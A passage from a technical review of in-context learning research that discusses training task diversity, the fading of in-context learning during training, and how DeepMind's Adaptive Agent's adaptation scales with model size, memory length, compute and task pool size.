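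More tasks also made outer training harder. With 2¹⁶ tasks, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. This plateau was longer with more tasks and shorter with more sequences per training step. Some runs were still on the plateau when training stopped at 50,000 steps, so a researcher who trains for a fixed number of steps could conclude that diversity prevents learning when it only delays it. Keeping the labels in a fixed order for part of each training batch removed the plateau. This gave the network something easy to memorise before general learning began.

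### Diversity as coverage

The number of tasks is a crude measure of diversity, since a thousand tasks may all be similar. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead measure which directions the training tasks cover. They return to linear regression but draw the task vectors from several families, each lying in its own subspace, as a plane lies within three-dimensional space.

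Suppose that in one family the answer depends only on the first input number, and in another only on the second. A task that uses both numbers equally never occurs in training, but it lies in the span of the two families, which is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding their members.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the best possible one-layer linear attention model solves such in-between tasks perfectly, apart from noise, when the context is long enough. They also prove what happens outside the span. If the test subspace is tilted away from a q-dimensional training span by an angle θ, the expected squared error is

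$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2.$$

With q = 10, a tilt of 30 degrees adds 2.5 to the error and a tilt of 90 degrees adds 10. At 90 degrees, the model does no better than always predicting zero, even with a longer context.

Averaging each input multiplied by its answer gives an estimate of the task vector that becomes exact as the context grows. The trained weights filter this estimate, keeping the directions that occurred in training and removing the rest. A one-layer model of this kind cannot represent the narrower rule that the two families never mix, so it generalises to mixtures. A single family spread evenly over the same span would produce the same filter, so the theorems depend on which directions training covers and do not require several separate families.

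The team tested these predictions on a six-layer GPT-2-style transformer with standard attention, trained from scratch on the same regression problems. As the context grew, its error fell almost to zero on new tasks within the span but levelled off near the value given by the formula on tasks outside it. The pattern also held for curves built from cosines or polynomials. After training on three basic curves separately, the transformer could learn mixtures of them. After training on only one, its error grew as the test curves moved further from that curve.

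Kwon and colleagues call the failure outside the span a fundamental limitation of in-context learning, which goes beyond their evidence from a one-layer model and small transformers trained on simple functions. Covering the directions is also not enough by itself. Eight random vectors are enough to span the eight-dimensional space of the earlier regression experiments, yet Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on 64 tasks failed on new ones. The families in the 2026 study each contain unlimited tasks, so the study does not show how many are needed within each direction.

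The same study argues that diversity can speed up outer training. When two families share some directions, those directions occur twice as often in training, so the network learns them first and then picks up the others quickly. Compared with training on a single family that spans the same directions, the calculated reduction is at most about 17% in the main part of the training time. The calculation assumes a relationship between the two stages of learning and is not a full proof, though simulations and small training runs agree with it. The predicted reduction disappears when the families share no directions, which may explain why Kirsch and colleagues found longer plateaus when the extra tasks were random scramblings.

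### How in-context learning can fade

The experiments so far suggest that a larger network, a larger memory state and a more varied pool of training tasks can all help in-context adaptation. In other experiments, however, in-context learning appeared during training and later disappeared, so it does not always grow steadily.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied in-context learning in a two-layer transformer. The context contained two labelled handwritten characters, followed by a third from the same class as one of them. The network had to predict the third character's label. Each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights.

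Both strategies give the right answer on training data, so ordinary accuracy does not distinguish them. The team therefore swapped the two labels in the context. With this change, a network gives the swapped label if it copies and the original label if it recalls. The network copied early in training, shifted towards recall between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and relied mainly on recall by the end. When the team replaced the familiar labels with new ones, accuracy rose early in training and later fell back.

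The network ended up with a hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues call "context-constrained in-weights learning". It recalled the character's label from its weights, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the context. When the label was absent, accuracy was barely above chance.

The two strategies competed for the first layer, which linked each label to the character before it when the network copied, and processed each label by itself when the network recalled. They shared the second layer, which found the relevant label and copied it to the output. This layer changed little during the switch.

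Because of this sharing, the strategy that eventually dominated also helped the other to appear. The team trained a network on data where labels changed from one sequence to the next, so that only in-context learning could work. The network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when the team gave it the finished second layer from the original run. In-context learning was thus easier to acquire when it was not the only strategy available. However, if recall was already fully formed, in-context learning never appeared.

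A small mathematical model captures the race between the strategies. In simplified form, its loss is

$$L=(L_{\text{copy}}+\mu)\,L_{\text{recall}}+\alpha C,$$

where the first two losses measure how far each strategy is from complete, and C grows when both occupy the network at once. The strategies share some parameters, and copying has fewer parameters of its own to learn, so it develops first. If μ is above zero, perfect copying still leaves some loss, and recall eventually replaces it. If μ is zero, copying is just as good in the long run and remains.

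This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. In the original task, the matching character in the context was usually a different drawing from the one the network had to label, which made copying harder. When the team made the two drawings identical, in-context learning persisted, and the same change worked in a larger, 12-layer transformer.

In the larger transformer, in-context learning also faded much more slowly under the original conditions and had not disappeared by the end of training. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the larger model also had a different architecture and saw eight labelled characters instead of two, so the slower fading is not clear evidence that in-context learning grows with scale.

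### Stable tasks and reliable evidence

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*, tested more generally when each kind of learning dominates. They drew on the idea from evolutionary biology that flexible traits are useful in a changing environment if there are reliable cues. They varied how quickly the correct answers changed during training and how often the examples in the context were accurate.

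In one experiment, each of 1,623 characters had a hidden label, 0 or 1, which could flip between training steps. The other used waves whose height and position drifted over time, with ten noisy points from the current wave in the context. After training a four-layer transformer, the team gave it contexts that contradicted the current task to test whether its answers depended on the context or the weights.

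When the tasks changed quickly and the examples were accurate, the network relied on the context. As the tasks became more stable, it relied more on its weights, and this reliance rose sharply as the tasks stopped changing altogether. But if the character labels in the context were always correct, the network kept using them even when the hidden labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that using the context is easy for a transformer, or that storing all the labels is hard to learn.

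The wave experiment changes stability and diversity together. Each new wave is a weighted average of the previous one and a random one, with weight α on the previous wave. Raising α slows the change between waves but also narrows their range. At α = 0.8, heights and positions vary only a third as much as when every wave is new. The network may therefore rely on its weights partly because there is less variety to learn. The character experiment avoids this problem because both labels remain equally common however slowly they change.

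Networks' use of context can also grow during training instead of fading. With stable character labels, networks used the context at first and gradually came to rely on their weights. With moderately stable waves, they began with a stored approximation and learned to use the context later, especially when the points were accurate. Ku and colleagues attribute this to networks first learning whichever strategy is easier, even if the other is better in the end. A measurement at a single point in training could therefore overstate or understate the in-context ability a network has at the end.

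These findings suggest that in-context learning is most at risk when a limited pool of tasks repeats over a long training run. The regression experiments show the same pattern. When Raventós and colleagues trained their small transformer on 1,024 tasks or fewer, it first moved towards ridge regression and then back towards the pool estimator. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled the time before it turned back. Above the threshold, it did not turn back even when the team extended training to two million steps.

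## DeepMind's Adaptive Agent: the effect of model size and compute

In the small supervised experiments, the researchers gave the network its evidence, but DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) has to gather its own by acting in a simulated 3D world. It may receive no reward until it has completed several steps in the right order. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports training AdA at seven sizes. To the DeepMind researchers' knowledge, the biggest was the largest network yet trained from scratch by reinforcement learning.

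### Tasks with hidden rules

Each task in XLand 2.0, the simulated world, sets a goal such as holding a black cube. The agent earns reward for as long as it meets the goal, so it scores more by meeting it sooner. Tasks also have production rules for how objects change. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear in their place. The agent always receives a description of the goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden from it.

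In a task called *Wrong Pair Disappears*, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start. One hidden rule turns a certain pair of objects into a black cube when they touch. Another destroys one of those objects if it touches a third. An agent that tries the wrong pair first can no longer make the cube in that trial. The objects return at the start of the next trial, so an agent that remembers its mistake can try the other pair. AdA behaved roughly like this, trying out combinations with one or two trials, and gathering the right objects and combining them more efficiently with more.

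The team generated its training tasks automatically. Each had a chain of one to four rules leading to the goal, up to ten irrelevant objects, and extra rules that led to dead ends. The main task pool held 25 billion tasks. Each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds, or 75 to 300 of the agent's time steps. Then everything reset except the agent's memory, and the agent started the next trial facing a random direction. Training episodes contained one to six trials, and test episodes up to 13.

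### The agent's memory and training

At every step the agent receives a small first-person image, the goal, any visible rules, its last action and reward, and the time and number of trials remaining. These pass into a Transformer-XL, a transformer that stores activations from earlier steps and attends to them later. Each of AdA's six layers stores activations from the past 300 steps. A stored activation can carry information from the steps before it, so in principle the agent can draw on the past 1,800 steps, enough to cover six of the longest trials.

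The outer training algorithm, Muesli, trains the network to predict rewards, future returns and its own action probabilities for the current step and the next four. It then shifts the action probabilities towards actions that look better than the agent's usual choice, limiting the size of each shift. An automatic curriculum selects tasks of suitable difficulty.

### What a score of 1 means

The available reward differs between tasks, so the conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* normalizes each task's score against a fine-tuned agent. The team took a copy of AdA from partway through training and trained it further on the test tasks until it stopped improving. A score of 1 corresponds to the fine-tuned agent's highest last-trial reward on the task, usually from a 13-trial episode, so an agent can score above 1.

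The fine-tuned agent is a demanding comparison for in-context adaptation. Fine-tuning took less than half a billion steps, or under 500,000 per task if divided equally among the 1,000 test tasks, whereas 13 trials provide at most 3,900. The fine-tuned agent also kept its memory, so its reward reflects both weight changes and in-context adaptation.

The 1,000 held-out test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, with new terrain and new combinations of goal and rules, so they mostly measure adaptation to tasks similar to those seen in training. The team also wrote 30 single-player and 28 two-player tasks by hand to cover a wide range of recognisable problems.

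The main single-player agent had a 169-million-parameter Transformer and trained for 100 billion steps. It scored above 0.8 on 40% of the test tasks with one trial and on 72% with 13 trials. At the 20th percentile, its score rose from 0.04 to 0.61. AdA's one-trial scores matched those of an agent trained only on one-trial episodes, so these gains did not come at the expense of the first trial.

### The comparison with human players

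The team recruited 100 people to play the 30 hand-written single-player tasks after practising on 23 others. Because people remember tasks they have played, each person played a given task in only one episode, which lasted one, two, three, five or eight trials. About 19 people played each combination of task and episode length.

Median scores rose with more trials for both AdA and the human players. AdA improved at least as steeply, especially over the first few trials. Some players had reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also rescaled the AdA and human results separately, each to its own lowest and highest scores. AdA's curve then lay above the human one. This rescaling makes it easier to compare how quickly AdA and the players improved, but it removes any information about which played better.

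On a few tasks, only people or only AdA succeeded. In *Spacer Tool*, the player must bring two objects close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. People could do this but AdA could not, probably because tasks that need a tool are extremely rare in XLand. People failed a version of *Small Workstation* that AdA solved, even though all its rules were visible. The player must combine eight objects on top of a tall plateau without knocking any over the edge, so the difficulty is probably control.

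The phrase "human-timescale" describes only how quickly AdA adapts to a new task after training. Its 100 billion training steps amount to more than 400 years of play at normal speed. The people had practised on 23 tasks, though they also had a lifetime of experience handling objects. The comparison is also less clean than the one on the 1,000 test tasks, because the Adaptive Agents Team kept the hand-written tasks out of training but used AdA's adaptation on them to choose the training settings for its best agent.

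### Seven sizes with equal training steps

The size experiment compared seven agents with 6 million to 265 million Transformer parameters, or 41 million to 533 million including the image encoder and other parts. Each trained for 75 billion steps on the large task pool, with the same memory length. The larger agents had wider layers, but all seven agents had six layers because adding more would also have lengthened the memory.

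Larger models scored higher, and the team reports that scores rose more steeply with model size in later trials. The paper shows this in charts and gives no fitted exponent, but one can be roughly calculated. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023), in *Parameter Scaling Comes for RL, Maybe*, read the median scores of the smallest and largest models off the charts. The table uses these approximate readings.

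| Trials | Score at 6M | Score at 265M | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | about 0.65 | 0.51 → 0.35 |
| 13 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.23 → 0.05 |

If the shortfall follows a power law in model size, the exponents are

$$k_{1}=\frac{\ln(0.51/0.35)}{\ln(265/6)}\approx 0.10,\qquad k_{13}=\frac{\ln(0.23/0.05)}{\ln(265/6)}\approx 0.40.$$

A tenfold increase in model size cuts the shortfall by about 20% on a single trial and by about 60% on the last of thirteen trials. By this measure, larger models benefit much more from experience.

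In absolute points, model size helps only slightly more with thirteen trials than with one. Going from the smallest model to the largest adds 0.16 to the one-trial score and 0.18 to the thirteen-trial score. The twelve extra trials raise the small model's score by 0.28 and the large model's by 0.30. But they close 55% of the small model's gap to the maximum score and 86% of the large model's. 1a3orn's claim that size helps mostly when there are multiple trials is therefore true of the proportional measure and barely true of the absolute one.

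The team found that model size had a particular impact on the 20th percentile of scores, and concluded that larger models can adapt to a broader range of tasks. This is a further reason to think that adaptation itself improved, because a higher median alone could have come from doing slightly better on tasks that the small model already handled.

The exponent of 0.40 is imprecise because the largest model's shortfall is so small. Five training runs of the agent with 23 million Transformer parameters, differing only in their random starting point, had median scores with a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Lowering the largest model's score of 0.95 by that amount gives an exponent of 0.25, and raising it by the same amount gives 0.83. Even 0.25 is well above the one-trial exponent, so it is more certain that the slopes differ than by how much.

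It is less clear that parameters are responsible, because memory size grows with them. The widest model has about 6.7 times as many activations per layer as the narrowest, so its memory holds about 6.7 times as many numbers for the same 300 steps. Kirsch and colleagues found that the size of this kind of state predicted in-context learning better than parameter count did. The experiment also did not test depth, which would allow an inner learner to do more sequential computation before each action.

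### The same models with equal compute

Comparing models after equal training steps favours large ones, so the team also compared them at equal compute. During reinforcement learning, the actors run the network to choose actions and collect experience, and the learner uses that experience to calculate changes to the weights. The team first matched the combined compute of the actors and learner, then the learner's compute alone. The table shows how many training steps each model received within each budget.

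| Transformer parameters | Steps, all computation counted | Steps, learner only |
|---|---|---|
| 6M | 97 billion | 92 billion |
| 23M | 44 billion | 76 billion |
| 42M | 27 billion | 65 billion |
| 57M | 23 billion | 58 billion |
| 75M | 18 billion | 51 billion |
| 169M | 9 billion | 32 billion |
| 265M | 5 billion | 23 billion |

When models were compared at equal total computation, performance peaked at around 57 million Transformer parameters and fell for larger models. When only the learner's computation was counted, performance kept rising up to the largest model, though less steeply than when models were compared at equal steps.

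The two results differ because of the compute used for acting. From the smallest model to the largest, the learner's compute per step rises about fourfold, while the actor's rises 37-fold. In the largest model, choosing one action takes 27.4 billion operations, six times as many as learning from it. This is odd, because acting only runs the network forwards, while learning also runs it backwards.

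The Adaptive Agents Team suspects that its hardware handled single steps inefficiently. The learner processes 80 steps together, but an actor must process each step as it happens.

The published dimensions suggest a more specific cause, the repeated processing of stored steps. Before a transformer can attend to an earlier step, it must convert that step's activations into "keys", which determine how well the step matches the current one, and "values", which determine what information it contributes. Transformer-XL stores the activations from before this conversion. Converting all 300 stored steps again at each of six layers would take about 26.5 billion operations in the largest model, nearly all the computation needed for an action. It also accounts for most of the computation per action at the other six sizes. The learner must do this conversion too, but it can spread the computation over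 80 steps.

If this is the cause, much of the compute used for acting is avoidable, because an actor could store the keys and values instead. Acting would then take under a billion operations per step in the largest model, compared with 4.4 billion for learning. The learner-only comparison is probably closer to the result for an efficient system, although it somewhat favours large models because it leaves out the compute needed to generate experience.

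The first comparison also gave the largest model little time to improve on the agent it imitated. All seven models spent their first 4 billion steps partly imitating the same trained agent, which had 23 million Transformer parameters, and the largest model received only 5 billion steps in total. The result is good evidence that a very large model is a poor use of that budget, but it shows little about what the model could reach with more training.

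The best model size may also change with the budget. *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best size grew as a power law in training compute, according to its abstract as quoted in Nathan Lambert's Interconnects newsletter article *Scaling laws for robotics & RL*. If the same holds for AdA, a larger budget would move the peak above 57 million parameters. The team did not measure this, since it tested only one budget for each way of counting.

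### Why the largest model needed a teacher

The imitation stage is a form of distillation. The team first trained an agent with 23 million Transformer parameters from scratch. This teacher then supplied action probabilities for the histories that the new agent, the student, produced by acting for itself. Alongside its usual training, the student minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}=\sum_{i=0}^{4}\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde\pi^{\,t+i}\,\big\|\,\hat\pi^{\,t}_{i}\big).$$

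Here π̃ is the teacher's action probabilities at step t + i, and π̂ is the student's prediction for that step, made at step t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π̂ is from π̃ and is zero when they match. After 4 billion steps, the team removed this term and trained the student by reinforcement learning alone.

The team tested distillation on the mixture of one-player and two-player tasks, with 22 billion training steps. Without a teacher, the model with 265 million Transformer parameters did much worse than the one with 23 million. 1a3orn reads the chart as showing that the larger model learned essentially nothing. When training began with distillation from a teacher, the larger model clearly beat the smaller one.

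Distillation also helped when the student was no larger than the teacher. The team trained a 23-million-parameter agent for 25 billion steps, then used it to teach a new agent with the same architecture. Even when the teacher's experience was counted toward the student's total, the student outperformed a teacher that kept training, especially at the 20th percentile. A third generation improved again, but by less. The team guesses that early experience leaves an agent with poor internal representations that later training does not undo, and that a student with a competent teacher avoids them.

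This resembles the bandit result of Duan and colleagues, whose network could imitate a better learning procedure than reinforcement learning alone had found. For AdA the problem was worse in the larger network, so if performance stays flat or falls with model size in an experiment without distillation, the cause could be a failure of outer training rather than a limit on the inner learner.

### Whether the results amount to a scaling law

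*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* claims "characteristic scaling laws" for network size in its abstract. The body of the paper more cautiously describes the relationship as roughly linear on logarithmic axes, which is "indicative of" a power law.

Seven model sizes show a trend better than two would, but their range is narrower than the paper suggests. The text gives it as three orders of magnitude in one place and two to three in another. However, 265 million is only 44 times 6 million, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude, and the range is 13-fold if all parameters are counted. Using the total parameter count as x also changes the exponents above to about 0.15 and 0.60.

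The fitted power law also depends on how the scores are scaled. It assumes that performance approaches 1 and never exceeds it, but a score of 1 is only the reward of one fine-tuned agent. If the best achievable median score were 1.05, the thirteen-trial exponent would fall from 0.40 to 0.27. Median scores are also already close to 1, which leaves little room for improvement. Extending the line to a model ten times larger than the largest tested predicts a score of 0.98 on thirteen trials, an improvement smaller than the 0.04 variation between runs. Testing whether the trend continues for much larger agents would require harder tasks or a stronger reference agent.

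Each size had a single training run, so a bend in the line could be noise. All the models were still improving when training ended, though more slowly than before. If the larger models had more left to gain, the measured slope is too shallow. The paper also lists one fixed learning rate, which may suit some sizes better than others because networks of different widths often train best at different rates.

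The shared teacher could bias the results in either direction. It was about four times as large as the smallest student and less than a tenth the size of the largest. The small students may have gained the most from a more capable teacher, which would flatten the curve. But the large students may have needed it more, as the largest model's failure without a teacher suggests, which would steepen it. The team gives the teacher and the unfinished training as possible reasons why the lines are not quite straight.

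The main text of the conference version omits some of this caution. It doesn't say that the trend covers only two to three orders of magnitude, and it refers readers to an appendix for the compute-matched results without mentioning that the biggest model may not be the best choice. The main text alone therefore gives a stronger impression than the data support. Instead of a "scaling law", it would be fairer to describe the result as a consistent upward trend over a 44-fold range, at equal training steps and with distillation.

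1a3orn explains that larger models had often brought no benefit in reinforcement learning, or had done worse, and that researchers had no theory for dividing compute between a larger model and longer training. In the post, 1a3orn treats AdA and DreamerV3, another agent that DeepMind described in the same month, as the strongest evidence up to then that adding parameters can help. DreamerV3 improved as it grew from 8 million to 200 million parameters, but the evidence came from a single chart covering two Atari games. DreamerV3 also learns by changing its weights rather than in context, so its results do not independently confirm that in-context adaptation improves with model size.

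1a3orn cautions that the compute-matched results leave the best balance between model size and training length unclear, even within XLand, and that the system is so complex that few teams outside DeepMind could reproduce it. 1a3orn also leaves open whether either paper is a real proof of scaling, and tentatively forecast that progress in reinforcement learning would remain slow compared with language models.

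Lambert objects in Interconnects that XLand is a closed world. An agent can eventually exhaust a game, whereas language has no obvious limit on how well a model can perform, and the AdA paper does not test whether the agent's abilities transfer elsewhere. This does not undermine the trend within XLand, but it means that the slope cannot be applied to other kinds of task, particularly since AdA failed on the tool-use task that its training distribution hardly covered.

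Later work has not produced a general law either. A year after AdA, *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (2024) still described scaling laws in reinforcement learning as elusive. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) found power laws like those of language models, but for agents that learn from recorded data and so do not have to explore. For agents that learn from reward, the range of training tasks may determine whether extra parameters help at all, as McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*.

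## DeepMind's Adaptive Agent: the effect of memory length and training tasks

The size experiment kept AdA's memory and task pool fixed. In other experiments, the Adaptive Agents Team varied the memory length, the network type, the number of trials in training, the task pool and the method of choosing tasks from it. Most of these smaller experiments used an agent with 23 million Transformer parameters, and each configuration was trained once. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* gives most of the results only as charts, so the direction of an effect is usually clearer than its size.

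### Memory length

Each of AdA's six layers can attend directly only to its own stored activations, but these carry information from earlier steps, so the memory can in principle span six times as many steps as each layer stores. The team stored 100, 300, 500 or 700 activations per layer, which gives memories of up to 600, 1,800, 3,000 and 4,200 steps.

Scores at the median and the 20th percentile rose with memory length, and they rose more steeply when the agent had more trials. The relationship was roughly linear on logarithmic axes. The paper's abstract lists this among its scaling laws, but the evidence is only four data points over a sevenfold range, less than there is for model size.

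Scores on the fifth trial kept rising as the team extended the memory from 1,800 steps to 4,200, even though five trials take at most 1,500 steps and so already fitted in memory. The team concludes that the network can more easily use activations it can attend to directly than information passed along from layer to layer. A layer with 300 stored activations can look back over only one of the longest trials, and a layer with 700 over slightly more than two. The network can use anything older only if it copied that information forward before it was clear which details would matter.

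Unlike the size experiment, the memory-length experiment enlarged the stored state sevenfold without adding parameters. Adaptation still improved, as one would expect from the results of Kirsch and colleagues.

Longer memory costs more computation, so the team repeated the comparison at equal compute.

| Memory (steps) | Operations per action | Training steps, all computation counted | Training steps, learner only |
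|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.0 billion | 31 billion | 39 billion |
| 1,800 | 2.6 billion | 17 billion | 36 billion |
| 3,000 | 4.2 billion | 11 billion | 29 billion |
| 4,200 | 5.8 billion | 8 billion | 25 billion |

Longer memory still helped, whether the comparison counted all computation or only the learner's. When all computation was counted, the agent with the longest memory trained for only about a quarter as many steps as the agent with the shortest. The benefit of larger models was less consistent across the two comparisons. The learner-only comparison may slightly understate the benefit of long memory, because multiplying the published steps by the published compute per step shows that the agents with the two shorter memories received about 25% more compute than the agent with the longest.

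Much of the extra computation also looks avoidable. Each additional stored step adds about 8 million operations to every action, almost exactly the number needed to recompute that step's keys and values at all six layers. This supports the explanation suggested above for why large models need so much computation to act.

There is little independent evidence at this scale. In a much smaller experiment, *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared agents trained with 200-step and 400-step memories on two grid-world navigation problems. The agent with the shorter memory scored lower on new tasks in both problems.

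XLand tasks also favour long memory in one respect. Their rules stay the same throughout an episode, so AdA never has to discard what it learned earlier. Run and Ding warn that when the environment changes, a longer history contains more outdated evidence as well as more useful evidence.

### Attention and recurrence

The team compared three kinds of memory in networks with 76 million parameters in total each. The simplest was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard recurrent network. The second combined a GRU with attention over 64 of its past activations, stored once every eight steps, so its attention reached back 512 steps. The third was the Transformer-XL with its usual 1,800-step memory. All three trained for 50 billion steps on the pool of 25 billion tasks, without a teacher.

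The Transformer-XL adapted best, and adding attention to the GRU closed most of the gap between them. The plain GRU did much worse, and the team concludes that recurrent networks cannot adapt in this task space.

Plain recurrent networks had adapted well in the bandit tasks of Wang and colleagues and of Duan and colleagues. A bandit player can play well by tracking a few running totals, but an XLand player may need to remember which objects it combined, what happened and where everything was. A recurrent network's single fixed-size state is poorly suited to storing all this.

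Still, the team's conclusion is stronger than its evidence. The team tested only one size of GRU with one training method. The largest Transformer also learned very poorly without a teacher, but the team didn't conclude from this that it was incapable of adaptation. The comparison shows that attention makes it much easier for outer training to find a good inner learner, but leaves open whether a recurrent network could implement one.

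### Training on more trials

In the experiments so far, training episodes contained at most six trials. Agents trained this way could keep improving for up to 13 trials, about twice as many as in their longest training episodes. They may have stopped improving because they had too little memory or too little training on long episodes. The team tested both explanations using agents with 23 million Transformer parameters, trained for 50 billion steps.

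The team lengthened the memory without adding computation by placing a GRU before the Transformer to summarise recent steps, then storing only every fourth step in the Transformer's memory. The same 300 activations per layer then cover 1,200 steps directly and 7,200 across six layers, enough for 24 of the longest trials. Adding the GRU alone made little difference.

| Most trials in a training episode | Memory (steps) | Result on later trials |
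|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,800 | Stops improving after 13 trials |
| 6 | 7,200 | No better |
| 24 | 1,800 | Clearly better |
| 24 | 7,200 | Best |

Agents with longer memory that were trained on more trials continued to adapt over episodes of more than 30 minutes. The additional trials had the larger effect, and longer memory did not help without them.

Outer training thus limited how many trials the inner learner could benefit from. When training episodes end after six trials, no reward depends on combining evidence from ten, so training does not push the weights towards doing so. A network of the same size improved further after different training, so the plateau at 13 trials was not the limit for a network of that size. Unfamiliar inputs may also have contributed to the plateau. AdA receives the time remaining until the last trial begins, which never exceeded 200 seconds in training but starts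 at 480 seconds in an episode of thirteen 40-second trials.

These results seem to conflict with the memory-length experiment, where longer memory helped agents that had trained on at most six trials. This is probably because the team lengthened the memory differently. In the earlier experiment, the agent stored more activations and did more computation with them. In this one, it stored the same number, spaced further apart, which extended its direct view from one long trial to four. This should have helped if only the length of time covered mattered, so the earlier gains may have come more from the amount of stored state. Alternatively, covering more time may have helped, but skipping steps lost enough detail to cancel out the benefit.

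*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar limit in a simple navigation task. It compares an agent trained on 300-step histories (about ten trials) with one trained on 1,500-step histories (about fifty). Both ran for 50 trials with a 1,500-step memory. The agent trained on long histories adapted more slowly at first, with a return of 0.751 on the tenth trial against 0.834 for the other. By the fiftieth trial it had reached 0.980, while the agent trained on short histories had fallen to 0.532. This decline with more experience is a more serious failure than AdA's plateau.

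One way around the problem is to stop the context from growing. *IterResearch* (2025) describes a language-model agent that works from a state of constant size, and reports that the agent can continue for far more rounds than it was trained on. The argument for this depends on the states late in a task resembling those seen in training. The result also concerns persistence on one long task rather than improvement over repeated trials.

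### Exploration on the first trial

AdA receives the number of trials remaining, so it could explore more on the first trial when others will follow. The team tested this by comparing its first-trial scores in one-trial and eight-trial episodes. If AdA gave up reward to explore, its first-trial scores would be lower in the eight-trial episodes, but the two distributions of scores over the test tasks were almost identical.

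One of the team's two explanations is that behaving the same way is optimal in XLand. The design of the task generator gives some support for this. The agent often gets a reward only after triggering the right rules in the right order, so looking for information and looking for reward are largely the same activity. Once the agent has found the chain of rules that leads to the goal, there is rarely a better one.

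In the hand-written task *Crafting Tree, Hidden Shortcut*, the visible rules lead to the goal, but a hidden rule leads there faster. Looking for the shortcut lowers reward on the current trial and raises it only on later ones, so whether the search is worthwhile should depend on how many trials remain.

The other explanation is that training discouraged exploration. AdA learned from the reward on every trial, and its training gave later rewards less weight. The conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* lists a discount factor of 0.99 per step. A reward that arrives n steps later therefore counts for 0.99ⁿ of its value:

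| Delay | Weight on the reward |
|---|---|
| One 75-step trial | 0.47 |
| One 300-step trial | 0.05 |
| Five 300-step trials | 0.0000003 |

When trials are long, giving up reward on the first trial is almost never worthwhile under this discounted objective, even if it would greatly improve the last trial. The team measures adaptation by the last trial, so it trained AdA for a slightly different goal from the one it tested. The discount may also explain why training on 24 trials helped. That training is very unlikely to have taught the agent to explore on trial 1 for the sake of trial 20, but it could have taught the agent to use a long history once it had one.

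*First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) identifies another way that training on total reward can discourage exploration. Suppose that the first arm of a bandit gives a higher reward than average but is not the best. Early in training, the agent has not learned to use what it discovers, so trying other arms only lowers its reward. Training then teaches it to stay with the first arm, and it never gets the experience it needs to learn to exploit a better one. The paper claims that longer training does not solve this, and its method instead trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. However, the agent in Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm bandit did learn to give up reward for information, perhaps because it could use the information on the very next pull.

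AdA's results do not separate these explanations. The eight-trial episodes were also longer than any in training, and two different ways of playing can earn the same score. A better test would use six trials and tasks with hidden shortcuts. If AdA does not plan its exploration, its large gains over repeated trials come from making good use of what it learns while pursuing reward, and an inner learner that also explored deliberately could gain more.

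### Learning from a demonstration

The team also tested how well AdA uses information from demonstrations. A fine-tuned agent controlled the first trial of each hand-written task while AdA's memory recorded the observations, and AdA then played the remaining trials. Although AdA had never trained on such demonstrations, its median score was higher with them than without them at every number of trials, but lower than the demonstrator's.

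The demonstrations helped most on short navigation tasks and on tasks that needed one or two rules. When a solution needed three or more rules, AdA tended to reproduce only some of the steps and then went back to exploring. Demonstrations did not help on long navigation tasks, probably because the demonstrations did not fit in memory. Demonstrations by people on six tasks showed the same pattern, and none of them enabled AdA to solve tasks that needed a tool. Some of AdA's weaknesses remain even when another player has done the exploring, so better exploration alone would not remove them all.

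### The number of training tasks

The team compared a pool of 200 million tasks with one of 25 billion. It trained agents with 23 million and 75 million Transformer parameters on each pool, for 25 billion steps.

Both agents scored higher on new tasks after training on the larger task pool, especially at the 20th percentile, and the larger agent gained more. The team takes this as a sign that large models are especially prone to overfitting a small pool, learning features of the training tasks that do not carry over to new ones. In regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, larger networks also needed a more varied pool before they learned a general method.

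The pool of tasks is less varied than its size suggests, because the team counts every combination of a world (the terrain and objects) and a game (the goal and rules) as a separate task.

| Pool | Worlds | Games | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Large | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

The number of tasks increased 125-fold, but the number of games increased only tenfold. The games contain the hidden rules the agent has to discover, so the tenfold increase may better measure how much more variety there was to learn.

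The agents also had time to train on only a small part of either pool. Each selected task ran for at least 30 trials. Even if every trial lasted only 75 steps, the minimum, 25 billion steps would cover about 11 million tasks, or less than 6% of the small pool. With episodes of ordinary length, the number would be closer to one million. Few whole tasks would therefore have repeated even in the small pool, so the large pool cannot have helped much by preventing such repetition.

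Worlds and games did repeat. In a million training tasks from the small pool, each world would appear about 250 times on average and each game about 20 times, compared with 20 times for each world and twice for each game in the large pool. A large network could plausibly learn particular terrains or sets of rules from the small pool and rely on them, which would not help on test tasks with new terrain and new games. The experiment changed worlds and games together, so it does not show which was responsible.

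Two pools are too few to establish a scaling law, but the abstract includes the "richness of the training task distribution" in its claim about scaling laws. All four agents began by imitating the same teacher, which had trained on the small pool. This may have reduced the difference between them.

### The complexity of the terrain

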